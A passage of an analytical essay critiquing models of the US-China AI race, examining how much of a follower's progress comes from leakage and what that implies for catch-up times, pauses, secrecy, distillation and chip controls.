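| 4 months | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 6 months | 45% | 68% | 80% |
| 8 months | 0% | 37% | 58% |

Changing the catch-up time from 12 months to eight therefore cuts the diffusion share from 80% to 45%, and we have no data for choosing between the two times because no leader has ever halted. Measuring the lag better doesn't solve the problem. With a 12-month catch-up time, Epoch AI's average lag of seven months gives a share of 70%, while the 93 days that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro give 98%. The share rises because the catch-up time is held at 12 months, when a closer follower should also catch up sooner. It would be strange to conclude that Chinese developers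 depend more on American ones because they have built a better model.

Relying on the 12-month judgment may also be circular. Someone who expects a follower to take a year to cover six months of progress probably already thinks it will slow down when there is less to copy. Gan's formula converts that opinion into a percentage without adding evidence for it.

The formula also assumes that diffusion fades in proportion to the gap. If the follower instead gained the same amount from copying each month until it caught up, the catch-up time would equal the lag, whatever the diffusion share. Some fading seems likely, since a follower eventually has little left to learn. But East German industries gained the most from each spy report when they were close to the West German level, which suggests that followers may also get better at copying as the gap narrows.

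#### Checking the figure against compute

Gan provides a way to test the 81%. In the main scenario, the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, or 58 times less. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, estimates the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one.

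Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute should have a third of the leader's research speed. But the main scenario gives the follower 13%. If we replace 13% with a third in Gan's full model and keep the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed, the diffusion share falls to 53% and the catch-up time falls to about 8.4 months.

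National totals are a rough guide, because Chinese developers may spread their chips across more companies or use fewer of them for research. Gan's value might be right for a China that had only domestically made chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. But a China with so few chips might be more than six months behind.

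### A model with no leakage

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* goes to the opposite extreme. It compares a leader that spends more on training every year with a follower whose budget stays the same:

leader's effective compute = C₀ × (gᵢ × gₐ × gₕ)^t

follower's effective compute = C₀ × (gₐ × gₕ)^t

C₀ is the effective compute the leader and follower both start with, and t is time in years. The yearly factors are gₕ for cheaper hardware, gₐ for better algorithms and data, and gᵢ for the leader's growing investment. Nothing in the follower's equation depends on the leader.

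That is a reasonable way to study what falling costs do for a small developer, but it doesn't show where gₐ comes from. If part of gₐ comes from leaders' papers and products, gₐ should fall when leaders become secretive or stop working. In these equations the follower would progress as before, so a government that used them to decide how much to spend on security would conclude that secrecy is worthless.

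The model does show that a long catch-up time needn't mean leakage. Suppose both developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year, with software improving threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. A six-month lag is then a gap of √15, or 3.9 times. If the leader halts and the follower's spending stops growing at the same moment, perhaps because investors lose interest in the race, only the cost trend of 4.5× a year is left. The follower needs 10.8 months to close the gap. Gan's formula would interpret a six-month lag and a 10.8-month catch-up time as 73% diffusion, although this follower copied nothing. (If software improves sixfold a year, the catch-up time is 9.3 months and the false diffusion share is 61%.)

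The choice of test can also lead a modeler to overstate leakage. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, even if the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. On a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last forever. By the paper's estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should make about 1.4 times as many errors. When the leader gets 10% of answers wrong, the follower gets 14% wrong and trails by 4 points. When the leader gets 1% wrong, the follower trails by only 0.4 points, with the same compute disadvantage. A modeler who estimated δ from that shrinking gap would infer a lot of diffusion even though none had occurred.

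### What goes wrong when leakage is overstated

The most direct mistake is to overestimate how long a leader can stop. Gan tests this by giving the follower more research capacity of its own and less diffusion, while keeping its lag at six months. Gan describes the followers in these cases as "closer in compute", but the cases also show what happens if the original diffusion share was too high.

| Diffusion share | Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time if the leader halts now | Last month in which both would keep a joint pause |
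|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | Never |

If a government believed the first row and paused for a year, but the third row were true, it would be overtaken after about seven and a half months.

The last column comes from a game in which both countries pause and pay for monitoring. In Gan's illustrative units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1.0, and cheating without being caught is worth 3.2. Cheating no longer beats cooperating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. The less time a cheater needs to catch up, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. If the other side has less than 6.9 months to respond, that much monitoring, at Gan's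 assumed price, costs more than the 1.5 each country gains by cooperating instead of racing.

That window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips that a cheater could use. With 81% diffusion, it falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. With no diffusion, it falls proportionally faster, from 6.0 months to 1.7, because a cheater's own research grows with compute, while diffusion doesn't. Overstating leakage therefore makes an agreement look longer-lasting as well as safer at the start. Cheaper monitoring would help in either case. By Gan's equations, halving its price would let the agreement last about 11 months even with no diffusion.

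One of Gan's more reassuring results depends on the same assumption. If a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits the whole time, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models after a year, but the leader still wins. The leader resumes work with three years' worth of new chips and by month 39.6 has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower loses because its own research is too slow. If its research ran at a third of the leader's speed, as a nine-to-one compute gap implies, it would reach that level at about month 34, before the leader resumed work.

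#### Slowing down instead of stopping

Gan shows that, with constant research speeds, a leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the follower had been keeping pace, the leader can slow to 20% of its old speed when diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, but only to 55% when diffusion supplies 45%.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research, by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this work before the cap. Under Gan's square-root rule, the cut to 15% would slow the company's research to about 48% of its previous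 speed. The table applies this slowdown to a leader with a six-month lead.

| Diffusion share | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| 80% | It shrinks toward two months of full-speed progress but never disappears |
| 45% | The follower overtakes after about 28 months |
| 0% | The follower overtakes after about 12 months |

These figures are rough because neither side's research speed would stay constant. But Larsen and Dean want to use the extra year to put a more lasting policy in place, and the last row leaves almost no margin for delays.

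Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The argument is sound, but the size of the slowdown depends on the diffusion share. In Gan's formula, a follower with 80% diffusion loses six months of progress in the year after the leader halts, while a follower with 45% diffusion loses two months before it draws level.

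Some conclusions hold whatever the diffusion share is. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require international coordination. The catch-up times above are all a year or less, so a lower diffusion share only strengthens that argument.

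#### What secrecy seems to buy

In the same formula, a small cut in diffusion, say 1%, lengthens the catch-up time by 1% of (catch-up time − lag), and a 1% cut in the follower's own research lengthens it by 1% of the lag.

| Six-month lag | 12-month catch-up time (80% diffusion) | 8-month catch-up time (45% diffusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Added by a 10% cut in diffusion | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |
| Added by a 10% cut in the follower's research | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
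| Added by halving diffusion | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

Someone who believes the 80% figure will value equal cuts from secrecy and chip controls equally. If the true figure is 45%, the cut in the follower's research is worth three times as much. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion has a smaller benefit, 2.9 months, but that is still more than the 1.5 months gained by cutting the follower's research by 25%.

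The error matters less for a leader that does not pause. Halving diffusion would lengthen a six-month lag by 3.3 months over the next year if the diffusion share is 80%, and by 2.2 months if it is 45%. A country that does not plan to pause therefore has a good reason to stop leaks even if the lower share is right.

### What goes wrong when leakage is understated

If the true share is 80% and a government assumes 45%, it will expect to gain 1.2 months from halving leakage when it would gain 4.4. It may then refuse to pay for security that is well worth the money. It may also reject a ten-month pause as too dangerous and keep racing, although the follower would need a year to catch up.

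Neither model can represent the theft of a finished AI system. Gan's diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, but a follower that stole the leader's weights could close all of it in a day. If this happened during a pause, the catch-up time would be zero, and the follower's own research would immediately start to put it ahead. A low estimate of the diffusion share therefore doesn't justify guarding weights less carefully.

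### Homegrown and American help

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that, for a country deciding whether to slow down, the number of months China is behind matters less than what the gap would look like after the slowdown. The capability they call "US-derived", as opposed to "homegrown", isn't the same as leakage, and its parts would respond differently to an American slowdown.

| US-derived help | Is it leakage from a leading AI developer? | What happens if American developers stop improving their models |
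|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | No | Supply can continue, and the chips can keep getting better |
| Distillation | Yes | It continues, but only up to the level of the existing models |
| Purchased training environments | Only if they carry a leader's know-how | Purchases continue unless the sellers stop too |
| Espionage and returning staff | Yes | The information stops getting newer |
| Research done with American models | Not in the sense of copying | The help continues at today's level |

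Putting the whole list into δ would exaggerate how much a slowdown would hold China back, because chips don't become less useful as the gap closes. Open research from the rest of the world is shared progress, though neither group explicitly includes it, and much of it would continue while American companies paused.

tilmanr and Schaeffer would deal with distillation first, because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix. That is a sensible way to set priorities without knowing its exact effect. But the channels affect each other. According to AsiaOne, Chinese organizations use American models' outputs partly to make up for restrictions on chips. Tighter chip controls could therefore lead to more distillation, and a model that reduces the follower's research while holding δ fixed would miss this.

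#### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has failed to act, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic says China is close now because of talent, access to American chips, and distillation, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

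We can check whether the 12 to 24 months are plausible with the lag formula for followers that rely on shared progress, ln R ÷ ln g, where R is the leader's compute advantage and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. Anthropic cites a study in which R is about 11 if the United States tightens its restrictions. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and that ending distillation would triple the compute Chinese developers need, which is near the top of what the evidence supports.

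| Assumption | Lead if software improves 6× a year | Lead if software improves 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11-fold compute gap, distillation worth nothing | 8.5 months | 10.6 months |
| 11-fold compute gap, distillation worth 3× | 12.3 months | 15.5 months |
| 50-fold compute gap, distillation worth 3× | 17.7 months | 22.2 months |

The lower end of Anthropic's range looks achievable if distillation is as valuable as assumed in the table. Even a 50-fold gap, which Huawei's projected share of Nvidia's 2027 output would imply, doesn't quite produce a 24-month lead. Anthropic might reply that the formula understates the lead, because the company expects developers with more compute to find better algorithms and use their models to build the next ones. That could make the lead grow faster than it has so far.

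ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, criticizes Anthropic's paper for considering only two futures. This is a serious problem for estimating leakage, because the paper leaves out two other cases. In one, the United States closes every loophole and China stays close anyway, through its own research and shared progress. In the other, China falls well behind for lack of chips while distillation continues. Without these cases, readers can't tell which policy produces the lead.

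Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and warns that stricter chip controls could undermine cooperation with China on verifying agreements. If Ding is right, even a correct estimate of the extra months wouldn't show that the policy was worthwhile. Ding's objection to Anthropic's short timeline seems weaker now than in May, since tilmanr and Schaeffer point to recent evidence that powerful AI may arrive sooner than people thought. Ding also questions whether Anthropic should be the one complaining about distillation, given its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, but the settlement has no bearing on how much distillation helps.

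### A model with separate terms

A better race model would separate what continues when the leader stops from what doesn't:

follower's growth = c + p + δ × gap

Growth is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the follower's effective compute, and the gap is measured on the same scale. The term c is the growth of the follower's own training compute, and p is the software progress that would continue without the leader, from the follower's own research and open research by everyone except the leader. The last term contains only what comes from the leader, including its publications, since those would also stop without it. In the cost comparison, however, published methods belong in the trend.

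The modeler should take the growth rates from data and vary how much of the follower's software progress depends on the leader, since that is the uncertain part. The table does this for a follower that is six months behind and has kept pace so far, with training compute growing fivefold a year. The fourth column assumes that the follower's spending stops growing when the leader halts, but hardware still improves by 1.5× a year.

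| Software progress that depends on the leader | Leakage's share of the follower's growth | Catch-up time | Catch-up time if spending stops growing | Added by halving leakage (spending still growing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 6× a year | 0% | 6.0 months | 9.3 months | None |
| Half of 6× a year, on a log scale | 26% | 7.0 months | 11.9 months | 0.5 months |
| All of 10× a year | 59% | 9.1 months | 19.4 months | 1.9 months |

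Even when all software progress comes from the leader, leakage accounts for only 59% of the follower's growth, and the rest comes from using more compute. The share would reach 80% only if a follower whose training compute grows about 2.2-fold a year kept up with a leader whose compute grows fivefold. That could happen under very tight chip controls, but the modeler would have to assume it openly instead of deriving it from a judgment about catch-up time.

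The table's growth rates are based on past data, so it would need new ones once AI does most AI research. The modeler should also run two other versions. In one, leakage doesn't fade, which makes the catch-up time six months in every row as long as spending keeps growing. In the other, the follower steals the leader's weights and catches up at once.

In every row, barring theft, a leader with a six-month lead could halt for five months and still be ahead. A 12-month halt would be safe only if the follower also stopped increasing its spending and most of the follower's software progress came from the leader. Stopping that spending growth adds 3 to 10 months to the catch-up time, while halving leakage adds at most 2 months, although we don't know which would be harder to achieve.
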